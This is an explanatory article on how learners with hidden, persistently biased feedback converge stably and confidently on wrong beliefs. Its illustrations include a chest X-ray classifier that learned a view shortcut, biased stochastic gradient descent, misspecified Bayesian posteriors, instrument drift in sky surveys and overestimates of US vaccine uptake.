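# Epistemic Identifiability: How Stable Learners Reach Confidently Wrong Beliefs When Feedback Reliability Is Hidden

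## Learning from feedback whose reliability is hidden

Epistemic identifiability is the question of whether a learner can reach a correct belief when some of its feedback is misleading and nothing marks which. The learner may be a neural network, or a statistical procedure that an astronomer runs on years of measurements. Either can train smoothly and settle confidently on a false belief. The name dates from January 2026, but statisticians and economists have worked on versions of the question for decades.

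A chest X-ray classifier shows the problem on a small scale. In *Stable but Wrong*, Zhang (2026) took a standard image network pretrained on ordinary photographs and trained it to tell X-rays of patients with cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart) from normal ones. The X-rays came from PadChest, a public collection that labels each image by view: AP if the beam passed from front to back, PA if it passed from back to front. Zhang chose the training and validation X-rays so that every enlarged heart was shown in AP view and every normal heart in PA view. After 20 passes through the 275 training X-rays, the network classified all of them correctly, and it scored 97.9% on 48 validation X-rays it had not trained on.

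The test set held 110 further films. Accuracy was 98.2% on the 57 that kept the link between disease and view. It fell to 39.6% (21 of 53) on the films that broke the link by showing enlarged hearts from the PA side and normal hearts from the AP side. A network that used only the view would have got nearly all of those 53 wrong, so this one must have used something else as well. It is hard to say how much, because with so few films the margin of error is about 13 percentage points either way. That is wide enough for the true accuracy on these films to be 50%, but not 98%.

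Zhang created the link only by selecting images, leaving the images and their PadChest diagnoses unchanged. "Unreliable" therefore has to cover feedback that is true but misleading for the task.

### The parts of the problem

A *learner* is anything that revises a belief or a rule for acting in response to what it receives. Here, the learner is the network. *Feedback* is whatever the learner bases its revisions on. The network's feedback is labels, while other learners may use rewards, measurements or somebody's report. An *update* is one revision, such as the small change to the network's internal weights after each batch of 32 films. An *experience* is one item of feedback together with the situation it belongs to, which for the network is a label and its film.

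*Hidden reliability* is whether a piece of feedback is faithful or misleading, which the learner never observes. It is usually written as a variable ρ, which is 1 for faithful feedback and 0 for misleading feedback. If a robot's rewards come from a sensor that sticks on some days, ρ is 0 on those days, but the robot's log doesn't record it.

The X-ray case fits this notation awkwardly. No single film has ρ = 0, because each film's label is correct, but the selection of films as a whole is misleading. The reliability was also hidden only from the network, which received pixels and labels. A person who tabulated diagnosis against view in the PadChest records would have seen at once that they matched perfectly.

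Errors in feedback come in two sorts, and the difference matters more than their size. Zhang and Li (2026), in *Stable but Wrong* (an earlier paper with the same main title), write an observation made at time *t* as

$$y_t = \theta^* + \epsilon_t + b_t,$$

where θ* is the true value, ε is noise and *b* is a bias the observer cannot see. Take a bathroom scale whose readings scatter by about 1 kg and also run 2 kg heavy. Over 100 weighings the scatter in the average shrinks to about 0.1 kg, while the 2 kg stays exactly where it was. That is a *persistent bias*: an error that does not average out as more feedback arrives. It need not be constant. In the astronomical surveys that concern Zhang and Li it drifts slowly, as the calibration of a detector does over the years, and it does its damage so long as something is left over after averaging.

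*Stable convergence* means that the learner's parameters or beliefs settle and stop changing much. It doesn't imply that the beliefs are true. The running average from the heavy scale settles at 72 kg for a person who weighs 70. *Confidence*, the strength with which the learner holds its belief, can grow at the same time, because the error bar around 72 keeps narrowing. Zhang calls a learner *stable but wrong* when its learning stays stable by a criterion suited to the task while the result stays displaced from an independently defined objective. Zhang proves that, for a simple class of learning problems, a lasting push in the updates is enough to cause this. An independently defined objective requires some *outside evidence*, information about the truth that does not pass through the suspect feedback. In the X-ray study, the 53 link-breaking films supplied this evidence, and without them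 there would have been no reason to doubt the validation score of 97.9%.

A quantity is *identifiable* if different values of it give different distributions of observations, so that enough data could settle which value is right. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the textbook form of this condition, which requires the map from values of θ to distributions over observations to be injective. On the bathroom scale, a weight of 70 kg with a bias of 2 kg produces the same readings as a weight of 72 kg with no bias. These two possibilities are *observationally equivalent*, so more readings from the same scale cannot distinguish them, though readings from a second scale might.

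The classifier was in the same position. "Call it cardiomegaly if the heart is enlarged" and "call it cardiomegaly if the film is AP" give identical answers on all 323 training and validation films. *Task-Aware Identifiability* (2026) has a cleaner example, in which corridors of different depths can produce the same image in an idealised single camera with no motion or known sizes as cues. A bigger network would not help, because the difference in depth is lost before learning starts. On this account, identifiability depends on whether the observations preserve the distinctions the task requires, regardless of the learner's skill.

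In a *closed loop*, the learner's beliefs affect its actions, and its actions affect which data it gets next. For example, a program that searches for a good material, and runs its next experiments where it already predicts success, collects little evidence from anywhere else. The X-ray classifier had no such loop, because its films were fixed before training began and its predictions could not affect which one came next.

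### Epistemic identifiability under unobservable reliability

Zhipeng Zhang and colleagues assembled these pieces in a preprint of January 2026, under the name *epistemic identifiability under unobservable reliability*. They define the setting by three conditions:

- each experience has a reliability that the learner never observes;
- a reliable experience and an unreliable one can be locally indistinguishable, so that inspecting a single experience does not reveal which it is;
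- the data come from a closed loop, in which the learner's evolving beliefs and actions help to generate its later experience.

Epistemic identifiability, for these authors, is the ability to avoid settling on systematically wrong beliefs under such conditions.

Because reliability is never observed, the learner cannot simply filter out feedback flagged as unreliable. The January definition of local indistinguishability covers only single experiences and leaves open whether a longer record could separate faithful from misleading feedback. For example, one padded invoice looks like an honest one, but a year of invoices from the same supplier may reveal the padding. If both kinds of feedback gave the same distribution over entire records, whatever the learner did, no method working from the feedback alone could tell them apart. The proposed remedy, a scheme called Monitor-Trust-Regulator that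 judges feedback by the learner's own behaviour in training, needs the longer record to be informative.

The closed loop makes the problem worse, because an early mistake can steer the learner towards data that confirm it. This is a good reason to study loops, but the problem can also arise without one, as it did with the X-ray classifier. Zhang's October definition of "stable but wrong" accordingly does not mention a loop. It covers both static bias, whose form does not depend on the learner's current state, and dynamic bias, where the learner's state affects the signal it learns from next.

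The word "identifiability" is also ambiguous. In statistics it describes a model and its observations, and a cleverer learner cannot improve it; only different observations or further assumptions can. The January paper uses it for something a learner does well or badly, and reports that its method is "associated with improved epistemic identifiability". The two uses differ in a case like the bathroom scale, where the true weight is unidentifiable in the statistical sense. A learner that starts with the right guess about the bias will still correctly report 70 kg, even though the readings could not have shown that this was the true weight.

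The point of the new term, as its authors present it, is to separate two questions that a designer might run together. One is how to learn stably when feedback is poor. *Robust learning* answers that with methods that limit the damage from noisy or extreme feedback, for instance by clipping large updates or by taking medians in place of averages. The other is whether to learn from a given experience at all. A learner can act on an answer to that through a *trust weight* *w*, a number from 0 to 1 that scales how much the experience changes it. An ordinary learner minimises the sum of its errors over all experiences; one with trust weights minimises

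$$\sum_i w_i\,\ell_i(\theta),$$

where ℓᵢ(θ) is the error of the belief θ on experience *i*. Setting *w* to 0 discards the experience, and a value in between keeps part of its influence.

The heavy scale shows why the questions are different. The mean and median of its readings are both 72 kg, because there are no outliers. Clipping would also fail, because the misleading readings are no more extreme than accurate ones would be.

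Trust weights cannot separate two rules that fit every training example equally well, as the X-ray case shows. Suppose an enlarged heart and an AP view each predict the label perfectly on the training films. Then ℓᵢ is zero for both rules on every film, so the weighted sum is zero for both whatever the weights. No division of the 275 films into trusted and distrusted ones could have favoured the heart over the view. The network needed films on which the two rules disagree, and the training set had none. Asking whether to learn from an experience is useful when good and bad experiences are mixed and something distinguishes them.

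### Where the term comes from and how much it can carry

The term belongs to a small group of 2026 preprints with overlapping authors. The January paper was followed in February by Zhang and Li's paper on measurement drift in long-running scientific surveys. In April, *Stable but Wrong: An Inference Limit in Galactic Archaeology* (Zhang, 2026) reused an earlier main title and applied the theme to the ages of stars and the history of the Milky Way. The October paper, the source of the X-ray example, is by Zhang alone and does not use the January term. All the papers from February onwards list Zhang's affiliation as the China Mobile Research Institute.

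Preprints can be posted without a referee's approval, so the series has to be judged on its evidence. The only replication in the October paper is Zhang's own, on a second image dataset. Zhang offers the X-ray study as a motivating example outside the main experiments, and does not claim that the perfect link between disease and view occurs in PadChest at large. The file recording which patients went into which set did not accompany the manuscript, so outsiders can't rebuild exactly the same split. These limits don't in themselves make the result doubtful, and a network learning a shortcut is an unsurprising finding in the field. But "epistemic identifiability under unobservable reliability" is currently a name for a combination of conditions, accompanied by some experiments. A formal, information-theoretic analysis remains future work, and the strongest support for the underlying claim comes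 from outside the series.

Much of the relevant work comes from statistics, where *A general theory of identification* (2020) unifies the various definitions of identifiability by treating it as a property of the relation between what one wants to know and what one can observe. In econometrics, *Identification of Unobservables in Observations* (2022) gives sufficient conditions for using observed variables to recover the value of an unobserved one in each individual observation. Research on combining expert opinion, including the classic papers by Winkler (1981) and Clemen and Winkler (1999), deals with experts who may be repeating one another. In that tradition, *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) proves that no fixed rule that uses only two reports and their common accuracy can be right both when one report copies the other and when the two are independent. However, *A Jury, Not an Electorate*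 (2026) shows that the answers of several language models can reveal how reliable each one is without an answer key, under stated assumptions about how they err and provided that reliability does not vary from question to question.

A closely related problem in philosophy is underdetermination, where rival hypotheses fit the same evidence. In machine learning, shortcut learning occurs when networks rely on features that predict the label in the training data but have nothing to do with the intended task. Zhang cites DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, who reported in 2021 that systems for detecting COVID-19 on chest X-rays had done this. Performative prediction is the theory of models whose use changes the data they later receive. In alignment theory, which concerns whether an AI system pursues the aims its makers intended, *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* treats the evaluator as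 the learner: systems with different aims can behave identically under a given evaluation, and running more of the same evaluation does not tell them apart.

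## Why stable convergence does not show that a belief is correct

A convergence theorem gives conditions under which a learner's beliefs approach some point. The theorem usually defines that point in terms of the feedback the learner receives, so the point need not be the truth. If the feedback is persistently wrong, the learner can converge as the theory predicts and still reach a false belief.

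### What convergence theorems guarantee

The oldest theorem of this kind comes from Robbins and Monro (1951), in *A Stochastic Approximation Method*. An experimenter wants the level θ at which the average response M(x) to an experiment equals some target α, but can observe only noisy individual responses. In testing a drug, θ might be the dose to which half of all subjects respond, while each trial shows only whether one subject responded (*y* = 1) or not (*y* = 0). The experimenter starts with a guess and adjusts it after every trial:

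$$x_{n+1} = x_n + a_n(\alpha - y_n).$$

With α = ½, a response lowers the next dose by half of *aₙ*, and a non-response raises it by the same amount.

Robbins and Monro prove that the mean squared distance between *xₙ* and θ goes to zero under three conditions. The responses must be bounded. The average response must never fall as *x* rises, and must cross α with a positive slope. The step sizes must satisfy

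$$\sum_n a_n = \infty \quad\text{and}\quad \sum_n a_n^2 < \infty.$$

Steps of 1, ½, ⅓ and so on meet both requirements. They add up to infinity, so the experimenter can reach θ even from a bad first guess. Their squares have a finite sum, so the noise averages out in the end.

Robbins and Monro define M(x) as the expected value of the response the experimenter observes, so the noise around M has mean zero by definition. They do not separately require errors to average to zero around the truth. Suppose a clerk wrongly records a tenth of the non-responding subjects as responders. If a share F of subjects actually respond at some dose, the recorded share is 0.1 + 0.9F, which reaches one half when F is about 0.44. The recorded responses still meet all three conditions, so the procedure converges on the dose to which about 44% of subjects respond.

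Stochastic gradient descent, the standard way to train a neural network, applies the same idea to an objective L(θ), which measures how wrong the belief θ is. The gradient ∇L is the slope of L. At each step the learner estimates the gradient from some data and moves θ slightly downhill. A point where the gradient is zero is called a *stationary point*.

Bottou, Curtis and Nocedal (2016), in *Optimization Methods for Large-Scale Machine Learning*, set out the conditions in their modern form. The objective must be smooth and bounded below, the estimated gradient *g* must have limited variance, and the steps must satisfy the two sums above. The average of *g* must also point sufficiently downhill on L, and its length must stay within a fixed multiple of the true gradient's:

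$$\|\mathbb{E}[g(\theta)]\| \le \mu_G\,\|\nabla L(\theta)\|.$$

An estimate whose errors average to zero meets this last condition automatically. If L is also strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards everywhere at some minimum rate, then with suitable decreasing steps the expected gap between L and its lowest value shrinks in proportion to 1/*k* after *k* steps. Without convexity, the guarantee is only that the expected size of the gradient cannot stay above any fixed positive value, and the learner may be approaching a poor local minimum.

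Persistent bias breaks the condition on the average of *g*. If every gradient carries a constant error *b*, then at the true minimum ∇L is zero while the average of *g* is *b*, and no multiple of zero is as large as *b*. Better step sizes do not help. *Second-Moment Stochastic Approximation Methods* (2026) gives a noiseless example in which the true value is 0, every gradient is too large by ε, and the steps are ½, ⅓, ¼, …, which satisfy both sum conditions. A learner that starts at the true value is at −ε*t*/(*t* + 1) after *t* steps, so it converges to −ε.

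Newer theorems treat bias in much the same way. *Last-Iterate Stationarity of Muon with Finitely Many Newton-Schulz Iterations* (2026) proves that with Muon, a recent optimiser for neural networks, the true gradient goes to zero despite persistent noise, provided that the noise is unbiased, the learning rates decrease and the momentum schedule is suitable. *Convergence of Momentum-Based Optimization Algorithms with Time-Varying Parameters* (2025) allows bias, but only if it eventually approaches zero.

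Some biases do fade in this way. When a program estimates a gradient by random simulation, the bias is typically proportional to 1/N, where N is the number of simulated samples, so the designer can shrink it by raising N during training. In the experiments of *Non-asymptotic Analysis of Biased Adaptive Stochastic Approximation* (2024), convergence was as fast as with no bias even when the bias shrank as slowly as *n*^(−1/4) over *n* steps, but the effect of a constant bias never went away. The clerk's mistakes create a constant bias, and the experimenter has no setting like N that would shrink it.

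The objective also depends on where the data come from. Bottou, Curtis and Nocedal point out that a learner that repeatedly samples from a fixed training set minimises its average loss on that set, and that it needs fresh draws from the population to minimise expected loss over the population. A convergence guarantee for the X-ray classifier would have covered only the 275 films in which disease and view always coincided.

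### A learner that settles in the wrong place

Zhang proves in the October paper that stable but wrong states exist, using the update

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\,(\nabla L(\theta_t) + b_t),$$

where η is a constant learning rate and *bₜ* is a bias that approaches a nonzero limit *b*. The objective L is strongly convex, with its minimum at the true value θ*, and its gradient does not change too abruptly. The learning rate is small enough that one step of ordinary gradient descent would bring any two starting points closer together. Under these assumptions the learner converges to a single point θ∞, at which

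$$\nabla L(\theta_\infty) = -b.$$

Since ∇L is zero at θ*, the two points must differ.

The proof replaces L with a shifted objective, L(θ) + *b*·θ, whose gradient is ∇L(θ) + *b*. The linear term moves the minimum without changing the curvature, so gradient descent contracts towards the new minimum exactly as it would have towards the old one. The difference between *bₜ* and *b* fades and does not affect where the learner ends up.

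Suppose L = ½(θ − 2)², so the truth is 2, with *b* = 1, η = 0.1 and a starting belief of 0. This is like having an instrument that always reads 1 when it should read 2. The received gradient is (θ − 2) + 1 = θ − 1, so each step multiplies the distance from 1 by 0.9. After *t* steps the belief is 1 − 0.9ᵗ.

| Step | Belief | Gradient received | True gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −1 | −2 |
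| 10 | 0.651 | −0.349 | −1.349 |
| 50 | 0.995 | −0.005 | −1.005 |

The received gradient goes to zero, which is the usual sign that learning has finished. The true gradient stays near −1.

Starting from 0, the learner moves closer to the truth but stops halfway. If it starts from 3, it passes the truth between the sixth and seventh steps and continues to 1. The received gradient shrinks smoothly throughout, so it does not indicate when the belief was correct.

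A smaller learning rate only delays the result. Ajalloeian and Stich (2020), in *On the Convergence of SGD with Biased Gradients*, derive a general upper bound on the final error. Part of that bound comes from the bias and does not depend on the learning rate. In this example that part is 0.5, and the learner's true loss at θ = 1 is also ½(1 − 2)² = 0.5, so the bound is exact.

*Stochastic Gradients under Nuisances* (2025) studies learners that must use an estimate of some quantity other than their target, and lists several ways to measure how far that estimate shifts the objective. Two of these are the squared distance between the original and shifted minima and the error in the gradient, both of which equal 1 in the example. Calculating either number requires knowing both objectives, and the learner has only the shifted one.

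Zhang claims only that the proposition shows such states exist in a simple convex case. Convexity ensures that the learner settles. If the objective were not convex and a learner following this update still settled, it would also be wrong, because its updates can shrink to zero only where ∇L + *b* is zero, and no minimum of L satisfies that when *b* is not zero. But a real network may not settle at one point, and the effect of bad data on its updates will vary with its weights.

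*Asymptotic Bias of Stochastic Gradient Search* (Tadić and Doucet, 2017) covers objectives with many local minima and saddle points. It separates the error in the gradient into noise that averages out and a bias that may last. For a broad class of smooth objectives, if the learner stays within a bounded region, the true gradient ends up no larger than a constant times the square root of the long-run bias. This bound limits the damage from a small bias, but the learner may still finish near a bad stationary point, as it could without any bias.

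Persistent bias can also make learning visibly unstable. Ajalloeian and Stich give an example in which the slope of the objective never exceeds 1 and the bias is −2. The slope is never large enough to offset the bias, so the belief increases without limit whatever the step size. Learning can also be unstable when feedback is right on average. Vastola (2026), in *On the stability of learning*, shows that when gradients are noisy and arrive only intermittently, the average belief can converge to the correct value while the variance around it grows without bound.

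A persistent bias can also arise without false feedback. *Optimization under Persistent State-Dependent Bias* (2026) analyses parameters that respond unequally to upward and downward pushes of the same size, so zero-mean noise no longer cancels out. The learner settles near the minimum of the sum of the loss L and an unintended penalty that grows in proportion to the noise.

### What clipping and medians can repair

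*Gradient clipping* caps the size of each gradient before the learner uses it. With a cap of 0.5 in the example above, the belief rises by 0.05 a step for the first ten steps and then approaches 1 as before. At 1 the received gradient is zero, and clipping leaves zero unchanged, so the learner still settles on the same wrong belief.

Clipping does nothing about a bias spread evenly over all the feedback, but it works much better when the same average bias comes from a few extreme errors. Suppose that 99 gradients in 100 are correct and the other one is too large by 100. The average bias is again 1, and without clipping the belief jumps widely around an average of 1. With the cap at 0.5, the rare false gradient can contribute no more than a moderate correct one, and the point where the updates balance moves to about 1.995.

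In the January preprint *Learning to Trust Experience*, Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2026) argue that robust methods often share the premise that all experience should contribute to learning. This claim seems too strong for the median, which can be almost unaffected by how extreme a false report is.

Suppose there are 100 reports of a quantity whose true value is 0. Sixty are honest and scatter around 0 with a standard deviation of 1. The other 40 are false and all give 5. The mean of all 100 reports is about 2. The median is about 0.97, because 50 of the 60 honest reports fall below that point. If the false reports had all given 5,000, the mean would have been about 2,000, but the median would still have been about 0.97.

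Statisticians call this situation *contamination*. In the standard model, each report comes with probability 1 − ε from an honest distribution and with probability ε from some other distribution, about which the model assumes nothing. These are the large-sample results when the false reports all give 5:

| Share of false reports | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.5 | 0.14 |
| 20% | 1.0 | 0.32 |
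| 30% | 1.5 | 0.57 |
| 40% | 2.0 | 0.97 |
| 60% | 3.0 | 5.0 |

The median is wrong in every row. If 40% of the reports were false, increasing their number from 100 to 100,000 would leave the median at about 0.97 and only narrow the error bar. Robustness limits the error, but only up to a certain share of false reports.

The *breakdown point* of an estimator is the smallest share of the data that someone must replace to push the estimate arbitrarily far away. Replacing a single report is enough to do this to the mean, however many others there are, while the median requires replacing half of them. With 60 false reports in the example, the middle of the list falls among the false ones and the median becomes 5.

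No estimator can identify the honest reports without extra information. If 60 reports scatter around 5 and 40 scatter in the same way around 0, either group could be the honest one. The median falls within the larger group, so it gives a good estimate if the majority is honest. The breakdown point measures how large a dishonest minority the median can withstand, but the user has to assume that the dishonest reports are a minority.

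Most of the answers also have to be correct for the particular type of problem. In one of Zhang's experiments, only 40% of the training examples had false answers, but these included every example of one type of problem, so the correct majority across the whole training set was of little use for learning that type.

### Is this only "garbage in, garbage out"?

A sceptic could say that the mathematics only restates the saying "garbage in, garbage out", because it was already obvious without a formal proposition that wrong feedback leads to wrong answers.

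This is largely fair as a criticism of the proposition's mathematics. Adding a linear term to a bowl-shaped function moves its lowest point, and a learner that descends the tilted function reaches the new lowest point. The idea is also not new. Robbins and Monro's definition of M already implied that their method finds the root of what the experimenter observes, and Ajalloeian and Stich showed in 2020 that their bound on the error from biased gradients cannot be improved in general.

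Ajalloeian and Stich also prove that a learner can still reach a stationary point of the true objective with biased gradients, so long as the bias is always smaller than the true gradient by some fixed proportion. Suppose the bias always cancels half of the true gradient in the example with the truth at 2. The learner then receives ½(θ − 2), which is zero only at 2, so it reaches the truth, but more slowly. Some practical methods rely on this. For example, when several computers train a network together, each may send only the largest entries of its gradient to save bandwidth. The result is biased, but the bias shrinks as the true gradient does. The damage therefore depends on whether the bias persists where the true gradient is zero.

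Zhang draws a corollary that is less obvious than the proposition. Under persistent bias, parameter changes, gradient norms, training loss and update sizes cannot, on their own, guarantee that a learner is close to the truth. The saying also doesn't address whether anyone would notice bad data, though people who use it tend to assume they would, perhaps from a loss that won't fall or predictions that make no sense.

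The learner in the worked example is observationally equivalent to a second learner for which the true value is 1 and the instrument is accurate. Both start from 0 with η = 0.1 and receive the gradient θ − 1 at every step, so their beliefs and the losses they calculate from their readings are identical throughout. An engineer with complete logs of both runs would get the same value for any statistic, even though the second learner is right and the first is wrong by 1.

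Engineers usually check a network on held-out data as well as its training loss, which catches a network that has merely memorised its training examples. But if the held-out readings come from the same faulty instrument, they are also 1, and the wrong belief passes the test perfectly. The X-ray classifier's 97.9% on validation films was this kind of result.

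## How a wrong belief becomes a confident one

A learner's confidence depends on its model of how feedback relates to the truth. If the model leaves out a persistent bias, more feedback can make the learner more confident in the wrong answer.

Bayesian inference makes this dependence explicit. The learner starts with a *prior*, a probability distribution over the possible values of θ. It also has a *likelihood*, which gives the probability of each observation for each value of θ. Multiplying the two and rescaling gives the *posterior*, the learner's updated distribution over θ. The learner is more confident when the posterior is narrower.

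Suppose the model for the bathroom scale treats each reading as the person's weight plus normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1 kg. With a wide prior, the standard deviation of the posterior after *n* readings is about 1/√*n* kg. This doesn't depend on the values of the readings, so after 100 weighings it is 0.1 kg whether they average 70, 72 or 700 kg. On the heavy scale, the true weight is then 20 standard deviations from the centre of the posterior.

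### Where the posterior settles

Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, worked out what happens in large samples when no value of θ describes the data correctly. Under certain conditions, the posterior ends up confined to a set of values that Berk called the asymptotic carrier. The set depends on the model, on the values the prior allows and on the actual distribution of the observations. In the usual modern statement, it consists of the values whose predictions are closest to the actual distribution in *Kullback-Leibler divergence*:

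$$D(p_0\,\|\,p_\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{p_0}\!\left[\log\frac{p_0(Y)}{p_\theta(Y)}\right].$$

Here *p*₀ is the actual distribution of an observation *Y*, and *p*_θ is the distribution the model predicts. The ratio measures how much more probable an observation is under *p*₀ than under *p*_θ. The divergence averages the logarithm of that ratio over observations drawn from *p*₀, and it is zero only if the two distributions are the same.

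Suppose a coin is fair, but the learner allows only two possibilities, that it lands heads 40% of the time or 70% of the time. The divergences are 0.020 and 0.087, so 40% is closer to the truth. If the learner starts with even odds and sees 50 heads in 100 tosses, the posterior odds are about 790 to 1 in favour of 40%. With 500 heads in 1,000 tosses, they are about 10²⁹ to 1. The learner becomes nearly certain of a false hypothesis because the posterior only compares it with another false one.

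Berk also showed that the carrier may contain more than one value, and that the posterior over those values need not converge. If a coin is fair but the learner's model allows only a 40% or 60% chance of heads, both values are equally far from the truth. Getting 516 heads in 1,000 tosses gives odds of about 430,000 to 1 for 60%, and getting 484 heads gives the same odds for 40%. As the tosses continue, a learner with this wrong model will keep switching between near-certainty that the chance is 60% and near-certainty that it is 40%.

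Berk (1970), in *Consistency a Posteriori*, gave conditions under which the posterior settles on a single point. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, extended the theory to models with infinitely many parameters, such as those for an unknown curve. Wang and Blei, in *Variational Bayes under Model Misspecification*, proved a similar result for variational Bayes, a fast approximation popular in machine learning. Learners whose beliefs affect which data they receive need further theory.

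Berk's theorem covers both the coin and the heavy scale, but only the coin learner could discover its mistake by checking the fit. If the chance of heads is 40%, 500 heads in 1,000 tosses is extremely unlikely. On the heavy scale, the divergence at the wrong weight of 72 kg is zero, so the check would find no misfit.

### Credible intervals under a wrong model

A 95% *credible interval* contains 95% of the posterior probability. When the model is correct and the sample is large, the Bernstein-von Mises theorem guarantees that these intervals are also confidence intervals, which means that if many researchers repeated the study, about 95% of their intervals would contain the true value.

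Kleijn and van der Vaart (2012), in *The Bernstein-Von Mises theorem under misspecification*, show that the posterior is still approximately normal in large samples when the model is wrong. It centres on an estimate that converges to the value closest to the data in Kullback-Leibler divergence, but its width may be wrong. A 95% credible interval therefore need not contain even this value 95% of the time.

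In their example, the model assumes that observations have a standard deviation of 1, but the actual standard deviation is σ. The 95% credible interval extends 1.96/√*n* either side of the average, when it should extend 1.96σ/√*n*. The interval contains the true mean only about 49% of the time if σ is 3, and more than 99.9% of the time if σ is 0.5. A wrong model can therefore make a learner either overconfident or underconfident. *Misspecified Bernstein-Von Mises theorem for hierarchical models* (2023) reaches the same conclusion for models with several layers of unknowns.

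Statisticians can correct the interval's width with the "sandwich" formula, which uses how much the data actually vary, but the formula doesn't move the interval's centre. After 100 weighings on the heavy scale, a 95% interval contains 72 as often as it should, because the assumed noise is correct, but it almost never contains 70.

### An instrument that drifts

In their February paper, Zhang and Li argue that hidden drift in scientific instruments leads to errors that are "intrinsically undetectable by any internal diagnostic" and that grow as data accumulate. They simulate a quantity whose true value is 0. Each observation has normal noise with a standard deviation of 1, and the bias increases by 0.002 with every observation:

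$$y_t = 0 + \epsilon_t + 0.002\,t.$$

The learner has a wide prior, knows the size of the noise and assumes that there is no drift.

Suppose the simulation runs for 1,000 observations. The bias reaches 2 by the end and averages about 1, so the posterior mean is about 1.0. The posterior standard deviation is 0.032, so the truth is about 32 standard deviations away. In this case, the typical error shrinks for roughly the first 80 observations, while the noise averages out, and then grows as more data arrive.

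The claim that nobody could detect this drift from the data is much harder to accept. Zhang and Li looked at the *residuals*, the differences between the observations and the final estimate, and reported a mean near zero and a reasonable variance. The mean must be near zero because the estimate is almost exactly the average of the observations. The variance should be about 1 if the model is correct, but after 1,000 observations the drift raises it to about 1.33, more than seven standard errors too high.

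An even simpler check is to fit a straight line to the residuals over time. The *t*-value of the line is its slope divided by the slope's standard error, and a value above 3 would rarely occur by chance. These are the average results to expect:

| Observations | Posterior mean | Posterior standard deviation | Distance from truth, in standard deviations | Residual variance | *t*-value of trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
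| 100 | 0.10 | 0.100 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.6 |
| 500 | 0.50 | 0.045 | 11 | 1.08 | 6.5 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.032 | 32 | 1.33 | 18 |

When drift is linear, the distance in the fourth column is always about 1.7 times the *t*-value, so a learner that becomes badly overconfident will show a clear trend in its residuals.

Zhang and Li also tried averaging only the latest 200 observations, but this did not remove the error. After 1,000 observations, it would make the error worse, giving an estimate of about 1.8. Discarding old data helps when the quantity itself is changing, but here the quantity is fixed and the instrument is getting worse, so the oldest readings are the best. But anyone who compared successive averages would see them rise from about 0.2 to 1.8, each with a standard error of only 0.07.

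The simulation also falls outside the paper's proposition that the estimate converges to the true value plus the long-run average of the bias if that average has a limit. Under linear drift, the average bias after *n* observations is 0.001(*n* + 1), which grows without limit, so the estimate never settles. It moves from about 1 to about 2 between the 1,000th and 2,000th observations, although a learner with a correct model would expect it to move by only about 0.02. The random-walk drift that Zhang and Li also simulated has no limiting average either.

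A constant offset does satisfy the proposition. If every reading is too high by 1, after 1,000 observations the estimate is again about 1.0 with a standard deviation of 0.032, but the residuals have variance 1 and no trend. As with the heavy scale, no test of the records alone can reveal the error. More data increase the confidence but leave the error at 1. Zhang and Li's claim that more data increase the error therefore holds for their linear drift, and their claim that no internal check can find it holds for a constant offset.

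Finding a trend is not enough to recover the truth. The learner could fit a line to the observations and take the line's starting value, which would be close to 0. This works only if the instrument was accurate at the start and the trend came from a change in the instrument, and the learner cannot confirm either assumption from the readings.

Zhang and Li's real example has the same structure. The Sloan Digital Sky Survey observed a strip of sky called Stripe 82 repeatedly over many years. Zhang and Li calculated the average colour of a selected population of stars, measured as the difference in brightness between two filters. The average rose steadily from year to year. They tested the trend with Kendall's τ, which measures how often the later year has the higher value across all pairs of years, and the *p*-value was far below 0.01.

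So an ordinary statistical test on the survey's own measurements found the drift. Zhang and Li could call it an error only because they knew, from outside the data, that the average colour of these stars should stay the same. Even then, the trend does not show which years are correct, or whether any are. They present the case as evidence that such drift occurs and do not claim that any particular astronomical result is wrong.

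### Very large vaccine surveys

Surveys of COVID-19 vaccination gave confident wrong answers that researchers could later check against an outside count. Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, in *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake*, published in *Nature* in 2021, compared three surveys with figures from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). They looked at the share of adults who had received a first dose:

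| Survey | Responses | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|
| Delphi-Facebook | about 250,000 a week | 17 points |
| Census Household Pulse | about 75,000 a week | 14 points |
| Axios-Ipsos | about 1,000 a wave | 4.2 points |

If the 250,000 Facebook users had been a random sample, the margin of error would have been about 0.2 percentage points, but the actual error was nearly 90 times as large.

Xiao-Li Meng, a statistician and one of the paper's authors, had published a formula in 2018 that explains how this can happen. For a survey that receives *n* responses from a population of *N* people, the error in the average is

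$$\text{error} = r \times \sqrt{\frac{N-n}{n}} \times \sigma,$$

where σ is the standard deviation of the answer across the population. The important quantity is *r*, the correlation across the whole population between taking part in the survey and having been vaccinated.

Suppose a survey gets 250,000 responses from a population of 250 million adults, 60% of whom are vaccinated. The square root is about 32 and σ is 0.49, so an *r* of only about 0.011 produces an error of 17 points. A correlation that small would be negligible in most research, but it is more than 170 times what chance would typically produce in a random sample, which is about 1/√*N*, or 0.00006. A random sample of eight people would also typically be off by about 17 points. Bradley and colleagues likewise put the effective sample size of the Facebook survey below 10.

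If the survey had recruited only 1,000 people in the same way, its estimate would presumably still have been about 17 points too high, but with a margin of error of about 3 points. Collecting 250 times as many responses made the margin about 16 times narrower without reducing the bias. Meng calls this the Big Data Paradox.

Reinhart and Tibshirani (2021), two of the survey's operators, responded to an earlier draft of the paper in *Big data, big problems*. They agree that the survey overestimated vaccination, but argue that its purpose was to track trends and compare places. A constant bias cancels out of such comparisons. By early May, the survey's ranking of the states agreed well with the CDC's (Kendall correlation 0.8). Even on 27 March, when the agreement was close to its worst, a random sample would have needed nearly 4,000 people to rank the states as well. Reinhart and Tibshirani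 also point out that some respondents may have answered incorrectly, whereas Meng's formula attributes all of the error to who responded.

This reply is strong on the rankings but weaker on trends, because the survey also overestimated how fast vaccination was rising, so its bias was not constant. Reinhart and Tibshirani report high correlations over time within each state, mostly above 0.8. But the share of people who have ever had a first dose almost never falls, and two series that both keep rising will be highly correlated even if one rises too fast.

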